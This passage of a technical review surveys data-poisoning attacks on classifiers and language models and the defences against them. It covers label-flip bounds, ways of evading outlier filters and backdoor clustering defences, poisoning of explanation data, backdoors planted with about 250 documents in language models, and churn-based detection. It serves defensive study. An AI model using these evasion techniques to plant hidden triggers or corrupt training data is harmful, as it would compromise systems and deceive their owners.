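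With one feature, *r* is easy to find. Suppose the classifier uses only connection attempts, and the attacker wants a connection with 35 attempts to pass as benign. The boundary has to move above 35, so the attacker has to flip every malicious training connection with 35 attempts or fewer. If the company collects twice as much data of the same kind, *r* roughly doubles.

With many features, Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether *r* is below a given number is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. They start from the known hard problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. They create a training example for each point and each link, and choosing a point corresponds to flipping its example's label. The printed proof has a gap because it relies on the classifier's constant *b* never being negative. If *b* can be −10, weights of 9 on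 every point's feature and 0 on the remaining feature fit all the original labels and give the test input the desired label with no flips. Adding enough all-zero examples with a positive label repairs the proof by ruling out a negative *b*.

Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper limits on *r*. For the lower limit, they split the training set into parts, find the exact minimum for each and add the results. The sum can't exceed *r*, because a classifier that solves the whole problem also solves every part. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test input with the desired label, train a classifier, and count the original examples it gets wrong.

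Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit on the minimum number of label flips ranged from 1% to 31% of the training set. In one case, flipping two labels among about 1,400 handwritten digits made a linear classifier label a 0 as a 4. The lower limits were much less informative, averaging below one flip on 11 of the datasets. For a set of 10,800 clothing images, the average limits were 0.01 and 1,390 flips, which leaves the true minimum very uncertain.

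A small *r* doesn't guarantee a successful attack either. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had found and trained a new classifier, it gave the desired answer for only 17% of the digit test points. The success rate was between 17% and 55% on the five datasets with the smallest upper limits, and between 54% and 100% on the others. The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may well produce a different one. On census data, flipping additional labels at random lowered accuracy sharply without making the attack more likely to succeed.

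The definition can also overstate the effort an attacker needs. If no line separates the clean classes, *r* also counts the examples that even the best line misclassifies. On film reviews described by their words, the upper limit averaged 1,758 flips out of 6,920 labels. A rival method based on influence functions, which requires knowledge of the victim's model, selected an average of 67 labels to flip and succeeded 61% of the time. A better measure of the attacker's task would be the number of errors needed to change the prediction minus the number made by the best unrestricted line.

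### Proofs for trees and nearest neighbours

One well-placed example can change a decision tree more than a thousand others. In the traffic data, "attempts ≤ 24" and "kilobytes ≤ 17" separate the classes equally well, and the clean tree uses attempts. Suppose an attacker adds one connection labelled benign, with 40 attempts and 40 kilobytes. The split on attempts now misclassifies one example and the split on kilobytes misclassifies none, so the tree switches to kilobytes. It then classifies a new connection with 30 attempts and 30 kilobytes as benign, while the clean tree would have classified it as malicious. Adding 1,000 typical benign connections instead would not have changed the tree.

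*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) describes a program that tries to prove that no such change is possible for a given input. It assumes that an attacker contributed up to *n* of the training examples, and checks whether the prediction would be the same without them. With 200 examples and *n* = 10, there are about 24 quadrillion possible clean datasets, too many to train a tree on each one. Instead, the program keeps every split that could be best after removing up to *n* examples, follows the input down each possible branch and calculates the range of possible class shares at the end. If the same class wins in every case, the prediction is safe. The calculated range can be wider than the real one, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

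For nearest neighbours, the minimum number of flips follows directly from the vote. If *k* is odd and *v* of the *k* neighbours support the prediction, the attacker has to flip

*v* − (*k* − 1)/2

of their labels. A unanimous vote takes three flips with *k* = 5 and eight with *k* = 15, whether the training set holds 200 examples or 200 million. An attacker who can add examples could instead place three mislabelled copies of the input in the training set, which would win a vote among five. Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use this built-in majority vote to guarantee predictions against a limited number of added, removed or altered examples.

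For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the right measure of poison can be either the number of flipped labels or their share of the training set, depending on where the flips lie. Changing one prediction takes a fixed number of flips near that input. Changing predictions throughout the feature space takes flips in every neighbourhood, and the number required grows with the training set. So when flips are scattered, their share determines the damage, as in the vote formula.

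### One budget, eight datasets

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) measures how damage grows with the budget when the attacker chooses the poison carefully. The attacker adds examples with fixed labels, half from each class, and picks their features to maximise the model's loss on the clean training data. Each feature can take any value between the lowest and highest in the training set. Budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clean data correspond to ρ of 4.8%, 9.1%, 13.0% and 16.7%. The table gives the average drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, over five random splits of the data.

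| Dataset | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| College (universities) | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| OJ (brand choice) | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| fgl (glass fragments) | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
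| Smarket (share prices) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The pattern of accuracy loss differs greatly between datasets. On Banknote, accuracy keeps falling as the poisoning budget grows. On Spambase, nearly all of the drop comes at the first step, when the attacker adds about 69 emails to a training set of 1,380. On the glass data, accuracy barely changes at 5%, collapses at 10% and then levels off. On Smarket, accuracy has almost no room to fall because the clean model is right only 51% of the time.

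Some of the levelling off probably reflects a floor in the accuracy score. Moreira Costa and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions unrelated to the true classes. On Spambase, it is close to 0 at budgets of 10% and above. A model that labels every email legitimate would also score 0, but it would be about 61% accurate because about 61% of the emails are legitimate. More poison can't push such a model's accuracy much lower without reversing its predictions. The model was still changing, though, as its loss on the clean training data rose from about 908 at a budget of 5% to 998 at 20%.

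Moreira Costa and colleagues suggest that datasets differ in how confidently the clean model classifies them, how easily its coefficients move, and how far poison can stray from real combinations of features. They didn't measure these factors or draw a general rule. The search for attacks can stop at a local optimum, so the table may understate the possible damage. They also kept the regularisation setting fixed, which makes regularisation weaker relative to the data in larger training sets.

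Even so, the severe damage to Spambase fits the results of Suya and colleagues for Enron. Most emails contain only a few of the words that a spam filter counts, so an artificial email with high values for many of them can lie far from any real one. A small share of such poison can therefore change the filter a lot.

### A stronger attack with the same number of examples

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the poison but kept its share fixed. They made weak, intermediate and full-strength versions of five attacks on models that learn from pairs of images and texts, such as photographs with captions. For four of the attacks, they reduced the strength to 20% and 55% by tying the poison less closely to the attacker's target. For the fifth, they weakened the changes to the images. The attack success rate was 8–10% for the weak versions, 35–56% for the intermediate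 versions and 70–100% at full strength.

They also measured how far the poison stood apart from clean data. One measure, neighbour disagreement, starts from an example and finds related examples by two routes, either through similar images and then similar texts, or in the opposite order. The routes lead to different examples if the image resembles one group and the text resembles another. In plots of such measures, the poison lies farther from clean data when the attack is stronger. For the full-strength attacks, the poison's median neighbour disagreement exceeded the clean median by 0.7 to 2.9 times the range of the middle half of the clean values.

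Measures of single pairs, such as how well an image matches its caption, mostly differed little between poisoned and clean examples. No single measure worked well for every attack. Neighbour disagreement, for example, caught 90% of the poison in one attack but 9% in another, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples.

The experiment is good evidence that the number of poison examples doesn't determine their effect. It is weaker evidence that the measures track what the model learned, because Li and colleagues calculated them from the training data using fixed, pretrained networks rather than the poisoned models. The setting that made the attacks stronger also changed the data directly, so some increase in separation was to be expected.

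Their theory explains why the poison examples have to pull in the same direction. To a first approximation, the effect of a group of poison examples is its share of the training data multiplied by the average pull of its members towards the attacker's goal. Opposite pulls cancel, as they did for the nearest-mean classifier with poison at 50 and −50.

### Results from language models

Two results from language models also conflict with the idea that damage depends on the poisoning rate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poison documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that, in small models,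 poison with little effect on its own could create a hidden backdoor when clean, contrasting data was added, even though this lowered the poisoning rate. A plausible reason is that the contrast teaches the model when to use the attacker's response and when not to. Simple classifiers can show a similar effect. If every training connection of exactly 13 kilobytes is labelled benign, a tree can learn the trigger only if some connections of other sizes are labelled differently.

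### When a single curve exists

When labels are flipped at random, chance determines where the poison lies, so it makes sense to plot one curve of disruption against the amount of poison for each classifier and dataset. The curve does not have to be straight, as in the earlier vote formula for nearest neighbours.

When an attacker chooses the poison and keeps placing it in the same way, a model's parameters often change at first roughly in proportion to the poison's share of the training data. Accuracy may fall only later, when the decision boundary reaches a dense part of the data, and then level off once the predictions are no better than guesses. Decision trees are an exception even at the start, because a tree stays the same until the poison makes a different split score best.

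Suya and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, under mild conditions, the worst possible damage can't fall as the poisoning budget grows, because an attacker with examples to spare can always make some of them resemble clean data. If measured damage falls at a larger budget, the cause is therefore chance or an attack that isn't optimal. Damage alone also can't identify a best poisoning rate, such as the 10% to 15% that the Birmingham group proposed.

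A single curve against the poisoned share ρ cannot describe the disruption if the placement, target or training method changes along with ρ. It also cannot describe attacks on one input or one trigger, where the number of well-placed examples can matter more than their share. Two studies that both report results at ρ = 10% are therefore comparable only if they also placed the poison in a similar way.

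## Can the effects of poison be told apart from ordinary variation, and can an attacker hide them?

Retraining a classifier on a fresh sample of clean data also moves its boundary and changes its feature importances. A shift is therefore evidence of poison only if it is larger than the differences among clean models. Paracha and colleagues published only one clean value for each measure, so readers can't tell from their tables whether the 12-degree turn on BotDroid, for example, is larger than those differences.

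### How much clean models differ

Engineers who regularly update models call this variation prediction churn. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the expected share of inputs on which two successive models disagree, which is the same as the disagreement rate. Suppose the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%. If the new model only corrects old errors, churn is 1%. If the two models never err on the same input, churn is 19%. In general, churn is at most the sum of the two error rates.

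Churn can be high even when accuracy hardly changes. Cormier and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which online news articles would become popular, first on 8,000 articles and then on 10,000 with three extra features. The random forest's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.1%, and the second forest corrected 107 of the first one's errors for every 100 new errors it made. These figures imply that the two forests disagreed on about 18% of the test articles. For a support vector machine on the same data, the corresponding figure is about 6%. None of the data was poisoned, so these rates reflect ordinary variation, and a disagreement rate of 10% would have been suspicious for the support vector machine but not for the forest.

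*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) measured churn, or disagreement between models' predictions, in small neural networks trained on census, credit and mortgage data. Models trained on half the data disagreed with models trained on all of it on 4.2% to 5.8% of test examples. For models trained on 95% of the data, the disagreement with the full-data models was 0.7% to 2.9%. The networks' ability to rank the two classes stayed about the same.

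Boundary angles vary too. Take a nearest-mean classifier with *p* independent features, each with standard deviation σ, and *n* training examples per class. If the true class means are a distance δ apart, the angle θ between the boundaries from two separate clean samples is given approximately by

cos θ = δ² / (δ² + 2(*p* − 1)σ²/*n*)

With 45 features and means two standard deviations apart, the angle is about 35 degrees for 100 examples per class and 4 degrees for 10,000. A 20-degree turn would therefore be within ordinary variation for the small dataset but well outside it for the large one.

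Cormier and colleagues prove a similar result for a smoothed version of churn. It applies to learners, including support vector machines, for which the effect of replacing one training example shrinks in proportion as the training set grows. For two independent training sets of size *m*, expected churn is at most a constant divided by √*m*, so quadrupling the data halves this bound. The effect of a fixed poisoning rate doesn't shrink in this way, so it is easier to detect in larger datasets, whereas a fixed number of poison examples generally becomes harder to detect.

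Feature importance can be even less stable. The traffic tree can split equally well on attempts or kilobytes, so if training breaks the tie at random, attempts will have an importance of 1 in about half of clean trees and 0 in the rest. An attacker can make the tree switch to kilobytes by adding a single connection. This changes the importances as much as possible, but the resulting tree looks like an ordinary clean one.

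### A test against clean models

An analyst with enough clean data can turn this comparison into a test:

1. Fix the training settings and a set of inputs on which to compare the models.
2. Draw 19 separate clean training sets, each the same size as the suspect model's, and train a model on each with a new random seed.
3. For each of the 20 models, including the suspect, calculate its average disagreement rate with the other 19.
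4. Rank the 20 averages.

If the suspect's training data were clean and came from the same population, each model would be equally likely to rank highest, so the suspect would do so by chance 5% of the time, or 1% with 99 clean models. The same test works for importances if the analyst replaces the disagreement rate with the total absolute change in the scores.

Testing many measures makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent measures and a 5% threshold for each, a clean model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Lowering each threshold to 0.5% reduces that chance to about 5% but requires at least 199 clean models for comparison. The analyst can instead combine the measures into a single score chosen in advance.

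The overall disagreement rate can also miss concentrated damage. In the earlier example, missing all 100 slow scans produced a disagreement rate of only 1%, within the range that Watson-Daniels and colleagues found after a small clean update. But ordinary churn mostly affects uncertain inputs. In their standard networks, equally good models already disagreed on 73% to 85% of the examples whose predicted class changed after the small update. If all 19 clean models flag every slow scan, the suspect model disagrees with all of them on those 100 scans. Counting the inputs on which each model disagrees with all the others, then ranking the models by that count, would be a more sensitive test for this kind of damage.

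Researchers who plant the poison themselves can run a more sensitive test by training a clean and a poisoned model on the same sample with the same seed, and repeating this for many samples. If poison turns the boundary by five degrees in the same direction every time, the effect is real even if clean models differ from each other by more than five degrees.

### Too little trusted data

The test needs 152,000 clean examples, enough for nineteen separate training sets of 8,000. Overlapping sets would make the clean models resemble each other too closely, so that a harmless suspect model could look unusual. Smaller sets would make the clean models vary too much and hide real damage. An owner with that much clean data could discard the suspect data and train on the clean examples instead, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* points out for defences that use trusted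 data.

Splitting the suspect data doesn't create a clean baseline. If 10% of the whole set is poisoned, about 10% of a random half is too, and models trained on different halves shift in the same way. The exception is when there are very few poison examples. A random half omits a single poison example 50% of the time, so the resulting models may fall into two groups. With ten poison examples, the chance of omitting all of them is about 0.1%.

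If each example has a date or a contributor attached, an analyst can look for poison by leaving out one month or one contributor at a time and retraining. This works when the poison is confined to a few months or contributors, but not when it is spread evenly across them.

Another option is to check whether new data match a small trusted sample, but an attacker can easily get past standard statistical tests. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) compared a million values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 with a million fake values that were all either −15 or 15. The Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one sample tends to rank higher than the other, gave a p-value of 0.99, which is no sign of a difference. Half of the fake values ranked below almost all the real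 ones and half ranked above, so the ranks balanced.

As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues propose transforming both samples with secret random polynomials before testing them. For example, squaring sends both −15 and 15 to 225, far above most of the real values. In simulations with nine polynomials, the combined p-values for poisoned samples stayed close to zero. The simulations covered only one feature and one symmetric pattern of poison, so they show that secrecy can help, but not that it would stop an attacker who planned for it.

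An analyst with no trusted data has to assume something about what poison looks like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls detecting backdoored examples without assumptions an ill-defined task. In the traffic data, a group of connections labeled benign that all transfer exactly 13 kilobytes could contain a planted trigger or come from a harmless backup program, and an analyst can't tell which from the numbers alone.

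### Poison, honest errors and a changed population

A large shift doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data, because annotators' mistakes and changes in the population can also cause one. For example, if the company installs a program that makes many connection attempts and transfers little data, a correctly trained classifier should start to accept some connections that the old one blocked.

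The inputs on which the old and new models disagree are the best place to look for the cause. An expert can label a fresh sample of them and count how often each model is right. Cormier and colleagues calculated how many disagreements must favor one model for the difference to be significant at the 5% level: 9 out of 10, 59 out of 100, or 527 out of 1,000. They wanted to confirm improvements, but the same counts can show that a new model is worse.

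| Cause of the shift | New training labels | Which model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resampling | Mostly correct | Each about half the time |
| Changed population | Mostly correct | Usually the new one |
| Honest label errors | Some wrong | Usually the old one |
| Label flipping | Some wrong | Usually the old one |
| Clean-label poison | Correct | Usually the old one, on affected inputs |

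These are tendencies, and several causes can act at once. The expert must also work independently of the process that labelled the training data, or the same false labels could end up in the check.

Honest errors and label flipping have the same entries in the table. If an attacker flips labels at random and a careless annotator makes random errors at the same rate, the two datasets have the same distribution, and no test on the data or the model can tell them apart. Only evidence from outside the data, such as access logs, could. When the errors aren't random, their placement can be a clue. Honest mistakes often fall on examples that resemble the other class, while an attacker may place poison wherever it does the most damage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, notes that anomaly detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate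 the poison.

### Getting past outlier filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked linear support vector machines protected by one of five filters. Each filter discarded 5% of each class. Depending on the filter, these were points far from their class average, far from that average along the line joining the two class averages, poorly fitted by the model, outside the main directions of variation, or far from their five nearest neighbours. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender would use.

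Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever filter was in place. The attacker got past the nearest-neighbour filter by clumping the poison together, so that each poison point had close neighbours. Clumping does little to weaken the attack. For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues prove that if the filter accepts a fixed convex region, poison at just two positions, one per class, can produce any model that the same amount of scattered poison can.

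The filters based on class averages are harder to evade because a small amount of poison barely moves the averages, so the attacker searched only among positions that these filters would accept. For the filter that removes poorly fitted points, the attacker first chose a harmful set of parameters, then looked for poison that those parameters would fit well. On Enron, an older attack without this step produced an error of only 10.0% against that filter.

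*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces such failures to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. But the attack on Enron only hid the poison in the training data and did not hide its effect on the model. Accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points, so the clean and poisoned models must have disagreed on at least that share of the test emails. Comparing the poisoned model with clean ones would easily have exposed the damage.

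### Backdoors that don't form a separate cluster

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples that are separated from clean ones in a network's learned representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that many earlier backdoor attacks on image classifiers produce this separation, then designed attacks that avoid it. They assumed an attacker who controls a small part of the training data but not the training itself.

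The attacker adds the trigger to images from every class but gives only some of them the target label. The rest keep their true labels, so the network can't fit the data by responding to the trigger alone. It has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image, which brings the poison's representations closer to those of clean images. The attacker also uses weakened and varied versions of the trigger during training, which spreads out the poison's representations, and uses the full trigger only in the attack.

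Triggered images with true labels weaken the backdoor and use up part of the attacker's poisoning budget. The full trigger makes up for the weakening because it is stronger than anything the network learned to ignore. Qi and colleagues report high attack success and a negligible loss of clean accuracy, while defences based on separation performed poorly, so a backdoor doesn't always cause separation. Cluster-based checks can still catch attackers who don't plan for them.

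### Distorting the explanation

An attacker can also interfere with the tools that explain a model. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (2021), target partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. For feature *c* and value *z*, the plotted value is

PD(*z*) = (1/*N*) Σ f(xᵢ with feature *c* set to *z*)

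The plot is an average over *N* rows of data, so changing those rows can change the plot even if the model stays the same. "Poisoning" here means corrupting the data used for the explanation, which need not be the training data. The attacker must be able to alter those rows and, to steer the plot, must also know the model's predictions or be able to query them.

Suppose a traffic classifier flags a connection only if it has more than 24 attempts and transfers less than 17 kilobytes. Half the rows in the clean data are below 17 kilobytes, so the plot for attempts rises from 0 to 0.5 at 24. If an attacker edits every row to show at least 17 kilobytes, the plot stays at 0 and the number of attempts seems irrelevant, even though the classifier still flags port scans as before.

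The distortion occurs only when the two features interact. In a linear score, attempts contributes the same amount whatever the values of the other features, so corrupt rows can move the line up or down but can't change its slope. Corrupt rows can also distort permutation and Shapley importance, so analysts should calculate explanations for the clean and suspect models on the same trusted rows.

### Stealthy poison in regression

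Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number instead of a class. The attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its loss, but not the defence. The attack maximises

α × (model's error) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

after putting the two terms on a similar scale. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. At α = 0.1, stealth dominates.

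A poison point's risk of detection is proportional to (*r*² − σ²)², where *r* is its vertical distance from the clean regression line and σ is the typical distance for clean points. The risk is zero when *r* equals σ, since many clean points are at least that far from the line, and it grows quickly as *r* rises above σ.

Such poison does limited damage when it is spread evenly. If a share ρ of the training data lies σ above the line, the line rises by ρσ, and the mean squared error on clean data is multiplied by 1 + ρ². The error therefore increases by 1% at ρ = 10%, 6% at 25% and 20% at 45%. An attacker who also chooses extreme feature values can tilt the line and do more harm.

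The experiments used four datasets, on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with poisoning rates from 0% to 45%. Without a defence, the model's error was lower when the attack was stealthier. But when stealth was the attack's main aim, most of the defences made the error higher than no defence did. These defences mainly remove, or give less weight to, training examples with large errors or unusual gradients. Once enough poison has moved the fitted line towards itself, clean points can have the larger errors, so the defence removes them instead. In an artificial example, one defence began to miss poison at a poisoning rate (ρ) of about 24%, even though it was given the number of poison points.

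The settings probably account for part of this failure, because the defences that discard a fixed share of the data were set to reject 40% of it even at low poisoning rates, so they had to throw away many clean examples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also assume that attackers may control a large share of the data, arguing that one flaw can affect many identical sensors. That is plausible for sensor networks, but less so for most of the classifiers discussed so far.

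The paper's own defence, BayesClean, is described as estimating how uncertain each prediction is and keeping only points close to the prediction. It did better than most other defences when poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data. But the experiments set the limit at half a standard deviation, which would discard about 62% of clean data if errors are normally distributed. The printed formula also doesn't match the paper's description, because it would accept any point with a value of 0, whatever the model predicted.

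### What hiding costs the attacker

People often reply that an attacker who has to evade several measures at once must settle for a weaker attack, and there is good evidence for this. When Koh and colleagues left out the filter that measures distance along the line between the class averages, poison equal to 1% of the clean data raised the error on handwritten 1s and 7s from 0.7% to 4%. When they included it, the attack had no appreciable effect. In 2026, the regression study found that stealthier poison did less damage, and in *TraceGuard* the weaker attacks of Li and colleagues were less successful and closer to clean data.

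Hiding the poison weakens it, but not always enough to protect the model. On the Enron dataset, the attacker got past all five filters and still raised the error rate eightfold. The regression attacker can also make up for weaker poison by adding more of it.

Neither of those attackers had to evade a comparison with clean models, which limits an attacker more firmly. Two models' accuracies can't differ by more than the rate at which the models disagree, so a poisoned model that must stay within 3% disagreement with a clean one can lose at most three percentage points of accuracy on the comparison inputs. An attacker therefore can't make a classifier useless without failing this check.

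The limit hardly affects an attacker who wants to change one prediction. Changing one prediction out of 10,000 adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the disagreement rate, far less than ordinary churn. Keeping the comparison inputs secret, as Cheng and colleagues do with their polynomials, would make it harder for an attacker to confine damage to inputs that nobody checks. It wouldn't help against a backdoor if none of those inputs contained the trigger.

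## Does knowing how poison changed a classifier lead to better defences?

Knowing how poison changed a classifier could help a defender choose which training examples to inspect, which settings to use, which kind of classifier to train, or which part of a trained model to repair. Paracha argues that existing filters check only the data, not the classifier's internals, and that using behavioural findings to sanitise data and set parameters would make models more robust. A test would compare a defence that uses the findings with the same defence without them.

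The number of neighbours, *k*, is the clearest case of a finding being used to choose a setting. This table uses Paracha's accuracies to show the effect, in percentage points, of raising *k* from 3 to 15.

| Dataset | Clean data | Stated ρ = 10% | Stated ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | −0.9 | +0.7 | +19.4 |
| CTU-13 | −1.3 | +1.4 | +15.5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +10.1 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +16.9 |

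On BotDroid, the larger *k* gives higher expected accuracy if the chance of an attack at 25% is above about 4%. For an attack at 10%, the chance must be above 54%. The choice therefore depends on the attack the owner expects. But the owner can already use the vote formula to see that a larger *k* is better against random flips, without inspecting a poisoned model.

Whether switching to a different kind of classifier helps also depends on the attack. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, forests held up well against random flips, but the backdoor succeeded against them almost every time. An owner who switched to a forest after seeing only the result for random flips would still have been vulnerable to the backdoor.

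### Early filters based on geometry

Most sanitisation assumes, as *Wild Patterns* (2017) argues, that poison must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so a defender can look for outliers. With label flipping, the difference lies in the combination of features and label. A port scan relabelled as benign has ordinary features for a scan, but its label differs from its neighbours'.

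*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) protects support vector machines by removing training examples that lie unusually far from others in their cluster. It clusters the data by features, then adds the label as an extra coordinate, multiplied by a weight ω. For each example, it computes the average squared distance to a sample of the same cluster. If a share *q* of the cluster has a different label from the example, the extra coordinate adds ω²*q* to this average. When 5% of the labels in an otherwise uniform cluster are flipped, a flipped example gets an extra 0.95ω² and a correctly labelled one gets 0.05ω². In a cluster split evenly between two labels, every example gets 0.5ω², so the label no longer helps identify flipped examples.

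Laishram and Phoha tested the method on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1. Adding 125 poison images lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 85.1%, and filtering restored it to 99.0%. With three digits and 4,500 images, 125 poison images lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 91.8%, and filtering restored it only to 96.1%. They measured accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. If the held-out parts contained poison, its false labels would have lowered the undefended scores and made the improvement from filtering look larger. They describe the method as insensitive to ω, which is true between 100 and 5,000, but accuracy fell to 91.7% at 10,000.

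Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, relabelled suspect examples instead of removing them. Their rule finds each example's *k* nearest neighbours and gives the example their most common label if that label has at least a share η of the votes. With two classes and η = 0.5, this condition always holds, so every example takes its neighbours' majority label. If flips are random with ρ = 20% and all seven neighbours truly belong to one class, the earlier vote formula implies that only 3.3% of the new labels are wrong.

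Paudice and colleagues tested the rule against a stronger attack that flips one label at a time, choosing the flip that most increases a linear classifier's loss on separate data. The flipped examples tend to lie far from the boundary, among examples of the other class, where relabelling works best. At ρ = 20%, the attack multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data and slightly above it on the digits.

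The defence slightly raised the error when there was no attack, because it also relabelled clean examples where the classes overlap. Larger values of *k* worked better against heavy poisoning, while smaller values were slightly better when there was little or no poisoning. Each training set had only 100 examples, and the defender chose *k* using another 100 trusted examples, which would have been enough to train on instead.

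Chan and colleagues proposed another filter in 2018, based on the complexity of the data. According to Paracha, it compares the model's performance with and without each training example and removes those that harm it. Unlike neighbour relabelling, which needs only the data, this filter also needs access to the model.

### How SecureLearn works

SecureLearn, the defence in Paracha's thesis, combines neighbour relabelling with extra training examples:

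1. Find each training example's seven nearest neighbours. If the most common label among them has at least 40% of the votes, give the example that label.
2. Remove examples that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean of the dataset.
3. Calculate how important each feature is to a surrogate model.
4. Make slightly altered copies of examples near the decision boundary, and train the final model on the sanitised data and the copies together.

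A label needs three of the seven votes to reach 40%. With two or three classes, some label always gets at least three votes, so the threshold has no effect. On the three-class IRIS data, every example takes the most common label around it, much as in the 2018 method.

The outlier rule can't detect a flipped label, because flipping a label doesn't change the features. The rule also doesn't specify how to combine deviations across features. If one extreme feature were enough for removal, and the features were independent and normally distributed, the rule would remove about 1% of the examples in a dataset with four features, such as IRIS, and 88% in one with 784, such as MNIST.

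Paracha calls the last two steps feature-oriented adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training uses a model's gradients to find harmful changes to the inputs, which doesn't work for trees or forests. SecureLearn uses feature importance instead. To make a copy, it changes the value *x*ᵢ of feature *i* by

0.01 × sign(fᵢxᵢ + 0.001)

where fᵢ is the feature's importance and the sign is +1 or −1. Importance scores are never negative here, and neither are pixel values or flower measurements unless someone standardises them first. The formula then adds 0.01 to every feature, whether it is important or not. Even with standardised data, the importance score can affect only the direction of the change, not its size. If the flower measurements are in centimetres, the change is also only a tenth of their recorded precision.

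### SecureLearn's results

Paracha tested SecureLearn on forests, trees, naive Bayes and multilayer perceptrons, but not on support vector machines or nearest neighbours. The datasets were IRIS, MNIST and USPS, a set of 9,298 scanned postal digits. The three attacks were random label flips, the outlier attack, and one that copied examples from one class and added them with a different label. Paracha calls the third a subpopulation attack, although it targets a whole class instead of a small group within one.

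The thesis evaluates SecureLearn through three sets of comparisons, which it calls a "3D evaluation matrix". The first compares SecureLearn's sanitisation with the two 2018 filters, the second covers the adversarial training, and the third tests the complete defence as ρ rises from 10% to 20%. The table gives the range of SecureLearn's recall (%) across all attacks and poisoning rates.

| Classifier | IRIS | MNIST | USPS |
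|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.5–100 | 83.4–91.3 | 89.2–95.4 |
| Decision tree | 83.3–97.9 | 77.4–85.5 | 79.8–87.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 92.6–98.0 | 57.1–58.5 | 76.6–78.2 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 97.0–100 | 97.1–98.1 | 97.1–98.4 |

Naive Bayes did badly on MNIST, but its recall hardly changed with the attack or the poisoning rate. It probably did badly because it treats neighbouring pixels as independent, so better sanitisation might not have helped much.

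Paracha also reports that SecureLearn kept accuracy at 90% or more for every model. This can't be accuracy in the usual sense. MNIST's ten classes are nearly equal in size, so a model with 57% recall classifies only about 57% of the images correctly. The figure makes sense if the thesis scored each class separately against the rest and averaged the results. Each mistake then counts against only two of the *K* classes, and an error rate *e* gives an accuracy of

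1 − 2*e*/*K*

For *e* = 43% and *K* = 10, the formula gives 91.4%. Over the three datasets, it gives averages of about 95% for naive Bayes and 96% for trees, close to the 94% and 96% in the thesis. Random guessing among ten classes would score 82% on this measure.

The detection rates are also hard to interpret. Neither random relabelling nor the neighbour rule depends on which classifier is used afterwards. Yet on MNIST, the reported detection rate for random relabelling is 52–66% with a forest and 96–98% with naive Bayes. Paracha puts the minimum detection and correction rates at 50% and about 30%, but the table includes values of 45% and 16%, respectively.

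Much of the comparison with older filters is unusable. The recall values for the Chan filter are the same on IRIS and MNIST in 35 of 36 cases, which suggests someone copied them from one dataset to the other. The table containing these values attributes them to Barreno and colleagues, but the graphs name Chan. The USPS results look more reliable, except those for the perceptron, where the two rival filters share some values. Average recall over the nine USPS settings was as follows.

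| Classifier | SecureLearn (%) | Paudice and colleagues (%) | Chan and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91.9 | 86.9 | 80.8 |
| Decision tree | 83.2 | 82.1 | 77.0 |
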